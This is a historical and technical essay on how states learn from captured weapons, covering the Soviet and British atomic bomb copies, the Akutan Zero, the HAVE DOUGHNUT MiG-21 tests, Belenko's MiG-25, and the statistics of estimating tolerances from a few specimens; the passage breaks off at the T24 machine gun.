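# Reverse engineering captured hardware: how far a physical object can replace missing know-how

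## What a captured object can pass on that documents cannot

Reverse engineering means working out the design of a finished object, and sometimes how to make it, from the object itself. Companies do it with rivals' products. States do it with weapons and machines they have captured, bought or salvaged, usually because they lack the know-how to build them or want to save the years it would take to learn. What a state gains from a specimen, a single example of the object, depends on how much of the makers' knowledge it can recover from the specimen and how much remains only with the people who built it.

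Some of that knowledge is explicit. People have put it into words, formulas, drawings or files, which anyone can copy, for instance by photographing them, without the author's help. The rest is tacit, meaning skill and judgement that people and teams have not fully written down, and perhaps cannot. Both definitions follow a 1995 article by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, which reappears as a chapter of MacKenzie (1996), *Knowing Machines*. Their everyday example is riding a bicycle. Most riders could not write instructions that would keep a beginner upright, so parents show the child what to do and let the child learn by trying and falling. People who have tacit knowledge must pass it on in person, or newcomers must develop it again. MacKenzie and Spinardi see no reason in principle why developing it should be easier the second time.

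### Why a bomb's blueprint was not enough

Much of the physics of nuclear weapons is public, but MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that designing them also depends on tacit knowledge, and that people who have the documents without the experience must partly reinvent the weapon.

Los Alamos was the American wartime laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In May 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Much of the extra work lay outside nuclear physics. No army or navy made the kind of gun the uranium bomb needed. Explosives had to be cast without cracks or bubbles, more precisely than any earlier use had required, and molten plutonium needed special crucibles.

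MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. Interviewees said a new designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook of the craft but had given up. The factories depended on the same sort of skill, because written specifications never covered everything and production workers had to learn to fill the gaps. For one bonding step in a cruise missile warhead, engineers tried several instruments for telling when a metal surface was clean, but none worked as well as a person looking at its sheen.

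Self-interest is a reason to discount some of this testimony. Weapons designers in those years were fighting a ban on nuclear tests, and it helped their case to claim that only long experience of testing could produce a competent designer. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but reply that laboratory staff who favoured the ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. They also concede that most of their interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons with little margin for error, where judgement matters more than it would in a crude bomb. The experience of other countries that tried to build from American information is therefore better evidence than designers' opinions of their own craft.

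### The Soviet bomb, 1945 to 1949

In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, met a courier in Santa Fe and gave him a description and a detailed diagram of the plutonium bomb. In this implosion weapon, a shell of chemical explosive squeezes a ball of plutonium until it undergoes a runaway nuclear chain reaction. The Americans tested one on 16 July and dropped another on Nagasaki in August. Moscow also had many other stolen documents. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, mentioned some 3,000 pages of new espionage material in September 1944, and a physicist who joined the secret police's atomic department after the war found about 10,000 pages in its safes, according to extracts from Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb in *Notes on Dark Sun*.

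Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, received Fuchs's papers in the second half of 1945, and he and his colleagues decided that copying the American bomb was safer than finishing their own design. Shamberg's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001) gives the official timetable. A decree of 9 April 1946 set up a secret design bureau with Khariton as chief designer. A second decree, on 21 June, called for designs of the main parts by 1 July 1947 and experimental bombs by 1 September 1947. The first Soviet test took place on 29 August 1949, almost exactly two years after the second deadline. The copy took about four years from the arrival of the papers to the test, slightly longer than the original bomb had taken.

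Khariton at first asked for 70 people, and officials questioned why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. By his account, which MacKenzie and Spinardi quote, Soviet scientists and engineers had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. They struggled to cast large, uniform blocks of explosive and to set them off at the same instant, and in 1948 the bureau brought in an experienced mechanical engineer because its physicists knew so little about production. The finished device differed only slightly from the American one.

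Missing skill explains only part of the four years. Some of the repetition came from distrust. Kurchatov feared that the papers might have been planted to mislead Soviet science, and the design bureau needed a good deal of experiment and calculation to be satisfied that they were genuine. Plutonium is a larger difficulty, because the Soviet Union had to build an entire industry to produce it, and MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that nobody can tell from the dates how long the design work alone would have taken.

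Shamberg, citing several Russian publications, reports that the theft saved about one year. Some former intelligence officers have claimed that it saved far more, while Khariton and Smirnov (1993), in *The Khariton version*, rejected the idea that spies rather than physicists were responsible for the bomb. Both sides had reputations to defend. But even if the theft saved twice as much time as Shamberg reports, people who had a detailed diagram of a weapon they knew had worked still had years of work to do.

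Besides documents, Britain had over twenty members of its wartime mission who had worked at Los Alamos, including Fuchs, and they compiled a working manual from memory. Their copy of the bomb still took five years, from 1947 to 1952, and it stopped being an exact copy when safety worries led them to alter the core. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, Dennis (2013) concludes from these cases that a shortage of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower, costlier and more prone to early failure, but seldom stops it. That seems about right, and it applies to much besides bombs.

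### What a specimen adds

Soviet engineers had American B-29 bombers to work from when they built their copy, the Tu-4, but in the same years Khariton had no finished bomb to take apart. A working bomb would have made much of the checking that Kurchatov ordered unnecessary. A working machine proves that somebody solved the problem with those materials and in that amount of space, which a drawing cannot do because it may be forged or may accurately record a design that failed.

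Knowing that a thing is possible is a great help to those trying to build it. MacKenzie and Spinardi credit the American explosions of 1945 with helping to turn a modest Soviet research effort into an all-out programme, and the news that a plutonium bomb had worked let Soviet planners concentrate on plutonium before uranium. A specimen gives this kind of assurance about each valve and weld inside it, whereas an explosion seen from abroad shows only that the bomb as a whole works. The assurance is limited, because a seller or an enemy can tamper with an object as well as with a document. Dennis, for example, imagines an unscrupulous supplier selling Libya slightly defective nuclear equipment.

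A specimen also shows choices that a drawing leaves open. Draughtsmen write for a factory that shares their habits, so they omit what any competent worker there would know, such as which sealant to use or how smooth to finish a surface that touches nothing. A foreign engineer can see the result of every such choice in the finished object, but not which choices mattered. One specimen gives only one value for each dimension and does not show the tolerance, the range within which that dimension may vary before the part fails to do its job.

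A copier can also use a specimen as a standard, testing the original and the copy on the same bench and comparing the results. The British bomb team had no such standard for its explosive lenses, the shaped blocks that focus the blast inwards. The castings shrank unevenly, and the team filled the gaps with PVC tape. It learned that the flaws were small enough to tolerate only from firing trials in the summer of 1952, the year of the bomb test. Firing an American lens alongside its own might have shown this sooner. But the test would have destroyed the American lens, and a copier with a single specimen can run few tests of that kind.

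### Knowing the thing and knowing how to make it

Engineers who study a captured object want two kinds of knowledge. Product knowledge covers its shape, materials, layout and performance. Process knowledge covers how to make it reliably, including treatments, tooling, the order of the steps, inspection, and the lessons of failed attempts.

A turbine blade from a modern jet engine is a piece of nickel alloy, often small enough to hold in one hand. It spins in gas hotter than the alloy's melting point and survives because cooler air flows through narrow passages inside it. A laboratory can scan the outer shape, map the passages with X-rays, and measure the alloy's composition. It can also cut and etch the metal to find out whether the blade is a single crystal, a structure that resists slow stretching in the heat. A well-equipped copier can get most of this product knowledge from one or two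 blades.

To make such a blade, a foundry pours molten alloy into a ceramic mould, around a ceramic core in the shape of the cooling passages. It then draws the mould slowly out of the hot zone of a furnace, so the metal solidifies from one end to the other. Afterwards it dissolves the core and heats the blade through a series of set temperatures and times, which gives the alloy much of its strength. The mould and core are gone before the blade is captured. The heat treatment leaves traces, because it affects the size and spacing of tiny particles in the metal, but more than one treatment can produce much the same pattern. The speed at which the mould was drawn is even harder to recover. A good blade carries no record of the castings that cracked or what the foundry learned from them. The copier has to guess at a process, cast a blade, cut it up, compare it with the original and try again.

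The British veterans of Los Alamos had a similar problem with plutonium. They could list the bomb's components clearly, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) gives a simpler example. Iran had ample information about gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, but many of its early ones went out of balance and destroyed themselves. The engineers eventually traced the fault to technicians who had assembled the parts with bare hands. At 60,000 revolutions a minute or more, a trace of sweat was enough to wreck a machine. A captured centrifuge would hardly have helped, because a properly assembled one doesn't show that the technicians wore gloves. At most, it might have shown the Iranians that the design was sound and the fault was their own.

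How quickly a copier closes such gaps depends on the skills, suppliers and factories it already has. Researchers who study how firms learn from outsiders call these absorptive capacity. The Soviet Union had a good deal of it in 1945. Its physicists had run a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, before the war, and its arms industry had just outproduced Germany's. Shamberg holds that Fuchs's papers could have been useful only to a country with science and industry at that level. Iraq had money but far less absorptive capacity. From the mid-1970s it bought vacuum furnaces, a press suitable for shaping explosives, and high-speed cameras for studying implosions, but it still had no bomb by the Gulf War of 1991. An Israeli air raid destroyed the programme's reactor in 1981, which complicates the comparison, but MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute much of the slow progress to a lack of skilled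 people.

### Operating, assessing, countering, copying

A state can do four things with a captured weapon, of which copying is the most demanding. Another is to have its troops operate the weapon. They need training, fuel, ammunition and spare parts, but not knowledge of how the factory made it, because the makers' skill is already in the hardware. Dennis compares this to PCR, the standard laboratory method for multiplying DNA. In its early years each laboratory relied on the one technician who could get it to work, but now a laboratory buys a machine and trains its staff to run it. A poorly prepared owner may still be unable to operate a weapon. Dennis notes that Libya under Qadhafi bought costly Western weapons that nobody in its armed forces could use.

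Assessing a weapon means finding out what it can do and what its limits are. This takes instruments, a test range, and engineers who know how their own side's equipment performs under the same conditions. Militaries call the testing and study of captured equipment exploitation, whether or not anyone intends to copy it. A state may need only one fact to counter the weapon, such as the radio frequency that a missile's guidance relies on.

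Copying a captured object requires process knowledge. A good workshop may produce one working example by hand-fitting parts and discarding the failures, but serial production, or repeated manufacture to a steady standard, requires suppliers and inspectors who get the same result every week. A rival that displays one copy has therefore not yet shown that it can make a hundred. Even if it could never build a captured missile, it may still learn how to jam it.

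The same distinctions apply to a trained AI model, which consists of numbers called weights, set during training and stored in a file. Anyone with the file, the software to run it and enough computing power can use the model without help from its developers. A thief can therefore copy a model as exactly as a document and use it like a captured machine. This does not settle how much the thief also learns about making the next model.

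## Studying a captured weapon to judge a rival's strength

A state needs far less process knowledge to judge a captured weapon than to copy it, much as a company can test a rival's AI model without knowing how the rival trained it.

The work usually follows the same order. A recovery team retrieves the object before weather, souvenir hunters or its owner can ruin it. Specialists make it safe, which on an aircraft includes dealing with the ammunition and the explosive charges in the ejection seat. Mechanics repair it. Pilots then fly it, or gunners fire it, alongside their own side's equipment under the same conditions, and someone turns the results into tactics that an ordinary pilot can remember in a fight. A competent air force already has people who can do all of this. They may have to make a missing part by hand, but they need only one, so it can cost a hundred times as much as the original.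 Studying a captured weapon therefore takes weeks or months, while copying one usually takes years.

Studying captured weapons was routine during the Cold War. James David's *From Captured MiGs to Space "Junk"* (2018), a National Security Archive compilation of declassified American records, reports that a small CIA staff acquired 1,815 foreign items in two years of the 1950s and had 922 of them analysed. The armed services acquired another 2,398. Examiners sometimes had very little time. When a Polish MiG-15 fighter landed in Denmark, the Danish government forbade test flights and gave British and American examiners five days with the plane.

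### The Zero from Akutan

On 4 June 1942, gunfire over Dutch Harbor, Alaska, cut an oil line in a Zero, the Japanese navy's main fighter. The pilot, Tadayoshi Koga, tried to land on nearby Akutan Island, but his wheels sank into a bog, the aircraft flipped, and he died. The crew of an American flying boat spotted the wreck on 10 July, and the third salvage party recovered it. It reached Seattle on 1 August. Navy mechanics near San Diego straightened the tail and wing tips and repaired the landing gear, and Lieutenant Commander Eddie Sanders flew it on 20 September. By 15 October he had made 24 test flights, so the Navy had its first set of results fourteen weeks after finding the aircraft.

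Sanders found faults in the captured Zero that American pilots could exploit. Above about 200 knots, its ailerons, the wing surfaces that roll an aircraft, became so stiff that it rolled slowly, especially to the right. Its carburettor relied on a float, so the engine cut out when the pilot pushed the nose down sharply. An American with a Zero behind him could push sharply into a steep dive, gain distance while the Japanese engine faltered, and then roll hard to the right. Several American aces later said that tactics based on these tests had saved their lives.

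The Americans had already examined nine Zeros shot down at Pearl Harbor. They learned that the aircraft had no armour or self-sealing fuel tanks, but they could hardly tell from wreckage how heavy the controls became at speed.

The Akutan Zero was captured too late to have much influence on the design of the F6F Hellcat, the American carrier fighter that outclassed the Zero from 1943, although that influence is the best-known claim about the captured plane. The Navy told Grumman, the Hellcat's manufacturer, to fit a more powerful engine on 26 April 1942, before Koga had taken off for Alaska. The first prototype flew on 26 June, two weeks before anyone found the wreck, and a prototype with the new engine flew on 30 July, while the Zero was still on its way to Seattle. The first production Hellcat flew on 3 October, when Sanders was halfway through his tests. Grumman received data from the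 captured aircraft, but the advice that mattered had come from pilots who had fought Zeros in the Coral Sea and at Midway.

American pilots also did not have to wait for the tests to learn how to survive against the Zero. Before Pearl Harbor, John Thach had used reports of its performance in China to work out his weave, in which two fighters repeatedly cross paths to cover each other's tails. The historian John Lundstrom points out that pilots who had already fought Zeros would be surprised to hear that someone had to dissect Koga's aircraft to find a way of beating them. He quotes Frederick Trapnell, who test-flew the aircraft and reported on 6 October that it matched the impression he already had from intelligence.

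The tests added precision, and probably authority as well. In 1940 Claire Chennault, an American airman working for China, had sent home a warning about the Zero, but War Department analysts dismissed it as nonsense because they thought the performance he described was impossible. Results from your own test pilot are much harder to dismiss. By September 1942, though, combat had already ended the doubts about the Zero's performance.

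### HAVE DOUGHNUT

In August 1966 an Iraqi pilot, Munir Redfa, defected to Israel in a MiG-21, the best Soviet fighter then in combat over North Vietnam. Israeli intelligence had arranged the flight. Israel lent the aircraft to the United States from 23 January to 8 April 1968, according to Richelson (2013). The US Air Force tested it at Groom Lake, the secret Nevada base better known as Area 51, in a project code-named HAVE DOUGHNUT.

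The Foreign Technology Division reported the tactical results the following year in *Have Doughnut-Tactical* (1969). To compare acceleration, pilots flew the MiG and an American fighter level and side by side, opened both throttles at the same moment, and noted which aircraft pulled ahead. They compared climbs in the same way. Mock combat began with one aircraft against one, following a planned sequence, and worked up to one MiG against four. Pilots also fired the MiG's cannon at ground targets and filled in questionnaires about the cockpit, once when it was new to them and again when they knew it well.

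The MiG-21 turned out to be a very good fighter with some exploitable weaknesses. Below 15,000 feet, it shook so badly above 595 knots that it was useless as a weapon, and the controls grew heavy well below that speed. The pilot could see nothing in a 50-degree cone behind him. The gun carried only 60 rounds, and the sight could not follow a target in a turn of more than 3 g, three times the force of gravity. On the ground, the engine took 14 seconds to go from idle to full power. But the aircraft was small, left no smoke trail and was extremely hard to spot.

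The advice differed for each American aircraft. The F-4 Phantom could control a fight if its crew drew the MiG below 15,000 feet, kept their speed above 450 knots and worked towards the MiG's blind cone. The F-105, a fighter-bomber, turned worse than the MiG at every speed and height, so its crews were advised to hit and run. The tests also showed that the F-105's radar warning receiver did not give its pilot enough notice to escape a MiG-21's missile.

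The evaluators in HAVE DOUGHNUT, the American tests of a MiG-21, found that the flights broadly agreed with published estimates and confirmed the tactics already in the manuals for fighting it. Their corrections were modest. In a sustained turn below the speed of sound, for instance, the MiG managed about a quarter of a g less than American charts had predicted. Yet the same evaluators wrote that no amount of technical publications or intelligence reports could replace what they had learned from the tests. They were asking for more foreign aircraft at the time, so they had a reason to be enthusiastic. Still, the two statements are compatible, because a pilot gains something from knowing that the estimate is right and more from having practised against the real aircraft.

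The tests seem to have mattered most for training. The evaluators recommended that fighter crews practise against aircraft unlike their own and proposed the small F-5 as a stand-in for the MiG. At first, secrecy kept the Navy from sharing the results with many of the pilots who needed them, and frustration over this was one reason it set up its Fighter Weapons School, known as Topgun. Richelson counts 172 flights over 55 days by a captured MiG-17 in 1969, and 52 more by a backup MiG-17. From 1977 to 1988, an Air Force squadron flew MiGs in Nevada so that ordinary American pilots could practise against them before a war.

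### Belenko's MiG-25

Viktor Belenko, a lieutenant in the Soviet air defence forces, landed a MiG-25 at Hakodate in northern Japan on 6 September 1976. Western governments knew the aircraft was extremely fast and feared that it might also be a superb all-round fighter. The Soviet Union wanted it back at once, and Japan planned to return it in mid-October, so Japanese and American specialists could study it only on the ground, for about five weeks.

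They first examined the aircraft at Hakodate with its power off, finishing on 22 September, according to a working paper at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. Two days later an American transport flew it to Hyakuri air base, where they could switch on its electronics and planned to run its engines with the airframe tied down. The Americans had also asked for measurements of the engine's infrared plume and of how strongly the aircraft reflected radar, but the test plan left these out for lack of time. The fullest public account is a Defense Intelligence Agency report of 30 September, in the library's *Japan* (1976), a folder of declassified papers.

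The specialists used hardness tests, magnets and chemical analysis to identify the metals. Much of the fuselage and wing skin was steel. They found titanium, which is lighter and copes well with heat, only in a few places such as the wing's outer leading edge. The pilot had a poor view, with no mirror and a solid bulkhead behind his head. Japanese experts told the Associated Press that the aircraft was much heavier than expected, carried no cannon, and was a high-altitude interceptor, not a dogfighter. They thought the Soviet Union had developed it to catch the B-70, an American bomber that never went beyond prototypes.

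This corrected an overestimate, but too late to affect the F-15, the fighter Americans most often compare with the MiG-25. The F-15 had first flown in 1972 and was already entering service.

Western analysts had overrated the MiG-25 as a dogfighter and badly underrated its radar. The radar used small vacuum tubes for much of its circuitry, at a time when American designers had largely moved to transistors, and popular accounts cite the tubes as proof that the aircraft was crude. But the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library papers also show that earlier estimates had put the main radar's power at about 200 kilowatts, while the examiners now thought it was 600 to 800. They judged the antenna far more advanced than anything they had seen in a MiG-21. A second radar on a different frequency measured range, so an opponent who jammed only the main one might still face a missile.

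Some people objected to the mockery at the time. *Foxbat 'a first-class weapon'* (1976), an article in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, argued that it was unfair to compare the MiG-25, which NATO called the Foxbat, with American fighters. The aircraft's job was to climb towards a bomber under the direction of ground radar, fire four missiles and return to base. Heavy steel and a powerful radar were sensible choices for that job. The article also reported that tests at Hyakuri had shown strong infrared emission, which Japanese Phantoms had the sensors to detect.

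Belenko may have been as useful as the aircraft. Other intelligence reports in the folder, which evidently draw on his debriefing, describe a regiment that began changing from the old MiG-17 to the MiG-25 in August 1975. It still had not received all 36 aircraft and had only five instructors. Ground controllers could in principle steer a MiG-25 to its target with the pilot's hands off the controls, but the system was unfinished and only for training. In combat, the pilot would have had to take over before firing. Examiners could miss these limits even after weeks of tracing the system's cables.

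### How a specimen misleads

Examiners cannot choose the condition of a captured weapon. After the 1967 war, Israel gave American specialists access to parts of the SA-2, the Soviet anti-aircraft missile that was shooting down American aircraft over Vietnam. But the vans that held its radar and computer were too badly damaged to study, according to the National Security Archive. Recovery teams can also cause damage. One group in New Guinea chopped the wings off a crashed Zero to move it and cut through the main spars, so it could never fly again. Even after a good repair, examiners can't be sure that a weapon performs as it did when new. The summaries that American intelligence published from tests of the Akutan Zero somewhat understated the Zero's performance, perhaps partly because the test aircraft had spent nearly six weeks upside down in a bog.

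It is hard to tell from a single specimen whether a fault belongs to the type or only to that example. The MiG-21 at Groom Lake turned slightly worse than the charts indicated. The evaluators concluded that the charts were wrong, and perhaps they were, but the aircraft had come from Iraq and had no factory support to keep it in tune, so its condition may have been the cause. A second MiG-21 would have helped settle the question. People also handle a single specimen carefully. The HAVE DOUGHNUT team flew only by day in good weather, sent a chase aircraft on every test, and towed the MiG to the runway to avoid taxiing it. These precautions were sensible, but an enemy pilot in combat would take risks that the team would not.

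The value of the evidence also depends on which version the examiners have. Redfa's MiG-21 was an early day fighter whose radar could only measure range. A table in the Foreign Technology Division report lists 417 aircraft of that model and its close relative in the world's air forces, compared with 1,162 of two later models, which carried a search radar. The blind spot behind the pilot was probably much the same in all of them, but the later models did not share the weak radar. Exported weapons pose a similar problem, because a seller may keep its best electronics or armour for its own forces. Belenko's aircraft was better evidence because it came straight from a Soviet front-line unit.

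Pilots are another source of error, and they can make a captured fighter seem worse or better than it is in enemy hands. A test pilot who has flown it for twenty hours doesn't know the tricks that its usual pilots have learned over several years. He may also be far more skilled than the average enemy pilot and get better performance from it. Repeating the cockpit questionnaire, as the HAVE DOUGHNUT team did, helps with unfamiliarity but not with the difference in skill.

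Findings from a captured weapon can also go out of date, because the rival may modify the weapon once it knows of the loss. The Soviet Union knew exactly which radar Belenko had given away, and from the late 1970s it fitted MiG-25s with a new one that could pick out targets flying below the aircraft. The examiners at Hakodate had seen no sign that the old radar could do this. A state that captures a weapon in secret can rely on its findings for longer, but it has to keep them from many of the people who could use them.

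### Wreckage in Ukraine

Belenko delivered only one aircraft, but Russia has launched so many drones and missiles since 2022 that Ukrainian investigators can compare wrecks and see how the designs change over time. They also list the electronic parts and trace the makers, many of which are in countries that have sanctions against Russia.

In October 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the 549 drones and missiles Russia had fired in a single night contained 102,785 foreign-made components, and he used the figure to press allies to close the trade routes. He said 100,688 of the components were in the drones. Ukraine had counted 496 drones that night, which works out at exactly 203 parts each. Evidently, investigators had settled on a standard figure from the drones they had taken apart, and someone had multiplied it by the number launched.

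That is a reasonable way to get a rough total, but it treats every drone as identical. Russian attacks normally include cheap decoys with far fewer parts inside, so the true number was probably lower. The count also doesn't show how hard a given part would be for Russia to replace, or how many Russia has in store. The makers' names are more reliable evidence than the total, because an investigator can read them off the chips, and a government can act on a name even if only one drone in ten carries that company's product.

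### When assessing is the better use

A state with only one example of a weapon often has to choose between testing it and taking it apart to copy it, because a dismantled weapon may never fly or fire again. If it has several, it can do both, as the Soviet Union did when its crews flew one interned B-29 while engineers dismantled another.

Assessing a captured weapon gives useful results sooner than copying it. The Navy had usable advice from the Zero in the year it found the aircraft. Copying it would have taken far longer and given the Americans an unarmoured fighter they didn't want. Assessment also helped crews get more from the aircraft they already had, since a Phantom crew who knew the MiG-21's speed limit could exploit it on their next flight. According to National Security Archive records, information that the CIA passed on about the SA-2 helped engineers develop countermeasures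 that cut aircraft losses in Vietnam, even though the American collection still lacked important parts of the system.

Errors also matter less in assessing a captured weapon than in copying one. If testers misjudge a turning rate by a quarter of a g, pilots can correct for it after a few fights, but a copier who gets an alloy slightly wrong may not find out until the engines start to fail.

This kind of study favours states that are already strong. The Americans could exploit the MiG-21's blind cone because they had fast fighters, trained crews and a range in Nevada where they could practise against the captured aircraft. A country without modern fighters might read the same report and have no aircraft that could use the weakness. Its government may see copying the MiG as the only way to benefit from it, however long that takes.

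## Taking an object apart: what measurement shows and what it hides

To copy a weapon, a government has to turn an object into instructions that a factory can follow. The Department of Defense's *US Army Reverse Engineering Handbook* (2006), or MIL-HDBK-115A, sets out how American engineers do this. The Army first issued the handbook in 1987, after a trial of nearly two years, to lower the price of spare parts, not to copy captured weapons. Single suppliers were charging too much, and the Army wanted drawings that it could give to their competitors.

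The Army's rules put its engineers in a position rather like a foreign copier's. To stay within the law, they may not see the manufacturer's private data or visit its plant, and nobody who recently worked for the manufacturer can join the team. They are much better off in other respects, because they can order new parts from a warehouse and send their drawings to factories that use the same standards as the manufacturer. Even so, the Army allows reverse engineering only after every other attempt to get the data has failed.

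### Before disassembly

The engineers begin by collecting whatever documents they can get, including repair manuals, parts lists, wiring diagrams and drawings of the larger assembly the part fits into. Foreign engineers copying the part may capture some of these documents too. But repair manuals seldom explain how the factory made a part, because mechanics order replacements instead of making them.

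The team also has to find enough specimens, since the Army warns that disassembly and material analysis may destroy some of them. The Army prefers new, unused specimens because engineers can't easily work out tolerances from worn parts, but someone copying a captured weapon usually has to accept wear or battle damage. Engineers can measure the current diameter of a worn shaft, but they can't be sure how much metal it has lost.

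Before taking the object apart, the team decides how to test both the original and the copy. The maker's acceptance tests, which each item had to pass before it left the factory, leave almost no trace on the object. Engineers who lack them must work out how the item might fail, ask specialists where such items usually break, and devise their own tests for overload, fatigue, vibration and temperature. In the Army's sample cost estimate, finding or writing the test procedures for a mechanical item takes 40 hours, compared with two hours to measure it. The test procedures for an electronic item take 120 hours.

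### Taking it apart and measuring it

Some information about a machine can be collected only while it is whole, so the team first runs it, photographs it, and records the clearances between moving parts, how far each part travels and how tight the bolts are. Later, the team samples the grease before cleaning anything, and bags and labels every part. In *Un-Building Blocks*, a US Naval Postgraduate School dissertation on reverse engineering, Garcia (2015) lists breaking things before understanding them as one of the ways such work fails.

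Engineers can recover the order of assembly only in part. Taking a machine apart shows them one order in which it will go back together, but the factory may have used another, with fixtures to hold the parts in line. A fitter may also have chosen a washer of the right thickness from a tray of twelve. The copier finds only that washer and may assume that the designer specified its thickness.

Measurement gives an accurate shape, but it is harder to tell which features matter. A bearing that fits its housing more loosely than the bearing maker's catalogue recommends may be a mistake or deliberate. A hole with no apparent purpose may have helped the factory make the part, in which case the Army wants the new drawing to mark it as optional. The Army also tells engineers to copy a wire at its full length even if it looks too long, because shortening it could change how the circuit behaves. Some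 manufacturers cut non-standard screw threads to frustrate copiers. Garcia's list of features without a function includes decoration, manufacturing defects and designers' mischief. Engineers who understand the machine can sort out most of these, while those who don't have to copy everything, which is safer but expensive and reproduces the original's accidental features.

Parts carry some evidence of how the factory made them. During the Second World War, American intelligence officers examined captured examples of the MG 42, a new German machine gun. *The New German Machine Gun*, an article in the wartime bulletin *Tactical and Technical Trends*, reported that its makers had designed it for faster and cheaper production, with many stamped and welded parts. Anyone who handled the gun could see the stamping and welding, but not the dies that had shaped the metal.

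### Identifying the material

A laboratory can list the elements in a metal part, measure its hardness and examine a cross-section to find how deep any hardened surface layer goes. These tests usually require cutting up the part. The Army suggests samples one inch along each side for chemical analysis, and warns that careless cutting can alter the hardness readings and mislead anyone trying to work out the heat treatment. Analyzing plastics often takes a month longer than analyzing metals.

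As with turbine blades, more than one heat treatment could have produced the same result. The analysis shows how much sulphur or phosphorus a steel part contains, but not the level at which the maker would have rejected the steel.

### How much a part may vary

The same problem affects every dimension, because a factory drawing needs a tolerance for each one and the copier has to estimate it from specimens that presumably all passed inspection. The Army recommends measuring at least two specimens and finding out whether they came from the same production batch, because parts from one batch may differ very little and share the same defects. Simple statistics show how little two or three specimens can establish.

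If a dimension follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), about 95% of parts lie within two standard deviations of the average. An engineer who measures n randomly chosen specimens can calculate an estimate, s, of the standard deviation, σ, which measures the spread. The relative standard error of s is then about 1/√(2(n − 1)), which is 50% for 3 specimens and 10% for 50. Under the same assumption, the 95% confidence interval for σ runs from s√((n − 1)/b) to s√((n − 1)/a), where a and b are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

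| Specimens measured | Relative standard error of the spread | 95% interval for the true spread, as a multiple of the measured one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 0.45 to 32 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 35% | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 24% | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 50 | 10% | 0.84 to 1.25 |

Suppose three steel pins measure 10.00, 10.01 and 10.02 mm in diameter. Their measured standard deviation is 0.01 mm, but the true one could be anything from about 0.005 to 0.063 mm. Limits three standard deviations either side of the average would cover nearly all of the maker's output, but those limits might be anywhere from ±0.016 mm to ±0.19 mm. A worn lathe could hold ±0.19 mm but probably not ±0.016 mm. If 50 pins gave the same measured standard deviation, the range would narrow to between about ±0.025 and ±0.037 mm. Few copiers have that many specimens, although Iraq had 50 to 100 of one missile engine.

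The calculation also understates the copier's difficulty, because it assumes a random sample of everything the maker produced. Three pins from one captured weapon may well have come off the same machine on the same day. Measuring them would then show little about how much the maker's pins varied over a year.

Even a perfect estimate of the maker's spread shows only how much the factory's parts varied, not the tolerance, which is how much variation the machine can stand. A factory with a fine grinding machine may keep its pins within 0.01 mm when 0.1 mm would do. Another may have poor machines but make every pair fit by matching large pins with large holes and small pins with small ones. A copier who measures those pins and holes separately will think that loose limits are good enough, then find that a pin picked at random jams or rattles.

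If the copier guesses tolerances that are tighter than the original ones, it will scrap usable parts. Suppose it sets limits of ±0.03 mm, but its machines produce parts with a standard deviation of 0.02 mm. About 13% of its parts will fail on that dimension. If each part has ten such dimensions, which vary independently, only 24% will pass on all ten. If the real limits were ±0.06 mm, 97% of the same parts would be good. The copier would be throwing away about three parts in four, nearly all of them usable, and might conclude that it needs better machines.

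If the factory guesses a tolerance that is too loose, bad parts will pass inspection. Some will not fit together. Others will fit but wear out after 20 hours instead of 200, and by then the factory may have built the same fault into hundreds of weapons. It is therefore sensible to start with tight tolerances and accept the scrap, at least for parts whose failure could kill the crew.

Engineers can avoid some of the guesswork by calculating a tolerance from what the part has to do. For example, they can work out how much clearance a shaft needs for its oil film, then make some parts at the limits and test them. The Army asks for something similar in a producibility study, in which engineers look for the widest tolerances that still let the parts fit and work. But this is design work, and a team that can do it for every part of an engine could probably design its own engine, though not as good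 a one.

### From drawings to a prototype

The Army expects the finished drawings to be complete enough for a competent manufacturer to make an interchangeable part without doing more design work or consulting the original designers. The drawings must therefore include process knowledge, such as unusual treatments, critical assembly steps and inspection rules, and the engineers must work out whatever they cannot learn from the object. They class each characteristic as critical, major or minor by what would happen to the finished item if only that characteristic were wrong. The original makers probably learned some of these effects from parts that failed.

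The Army tests the drawings by having outside firms build the prototype from them. Engineers who have spent months with the original can fill gaps in a drawing without noticing, but an outside firm has to ask. The Army records every request to depart from the drawings, inspects and tests the prototype, and then corrects the drawings. A foreign copier could get much the same benefit by having one institute prepare the drawings and a distant factory build from them.

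Even a successful prototype does not show how much scrap a factory will produce. The original maker knew its scrap rate and may have spent years reducing it, while the copier learns its own only when production starts. An engineer who wants to lighten a bracket also cannot know whether the makers tried a lighter one and it cracked.

For some parts, American officials have doubted that drawings could ever be enough. The Department of Defense marks spare parts with codes, reprinted in the handbook, that show what prevents it from buying them competitively. Code M is for parts that need master tooling which the government can't supply to other firms. Code N is for parts whose precision depends on special test or inspection facilities. Code Y is for unstable designs, including those where the factory's yield of good parts is still low. Code V is for high-reliability parts for which engineers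 have decided that they can neither obtain the data to define the limits of reliability nor write an adequate specification. Code V in effect marks parts that depend on tacit knowledge, since the Pentagon could buy as many of them as it liked from a friendly manufacturer and still did not expect to get on paper what made them reliable.

### The T24 and its cartridge

A copier who changes the design can go wrong even with excellent measurements. The US Ordnance Department routinely measured, weighed and photographed every component of captured small arms, according to the firearms writer Frank Iannamico. The War Department then asked Saginaw Steering Gear, a division of General Motors, to build two copies of the MG 42 that would fire the American .30-06 cartridge. The firearms history website Forgotten Weapons has photographs of the resulting gun, the T24, and the original test report.

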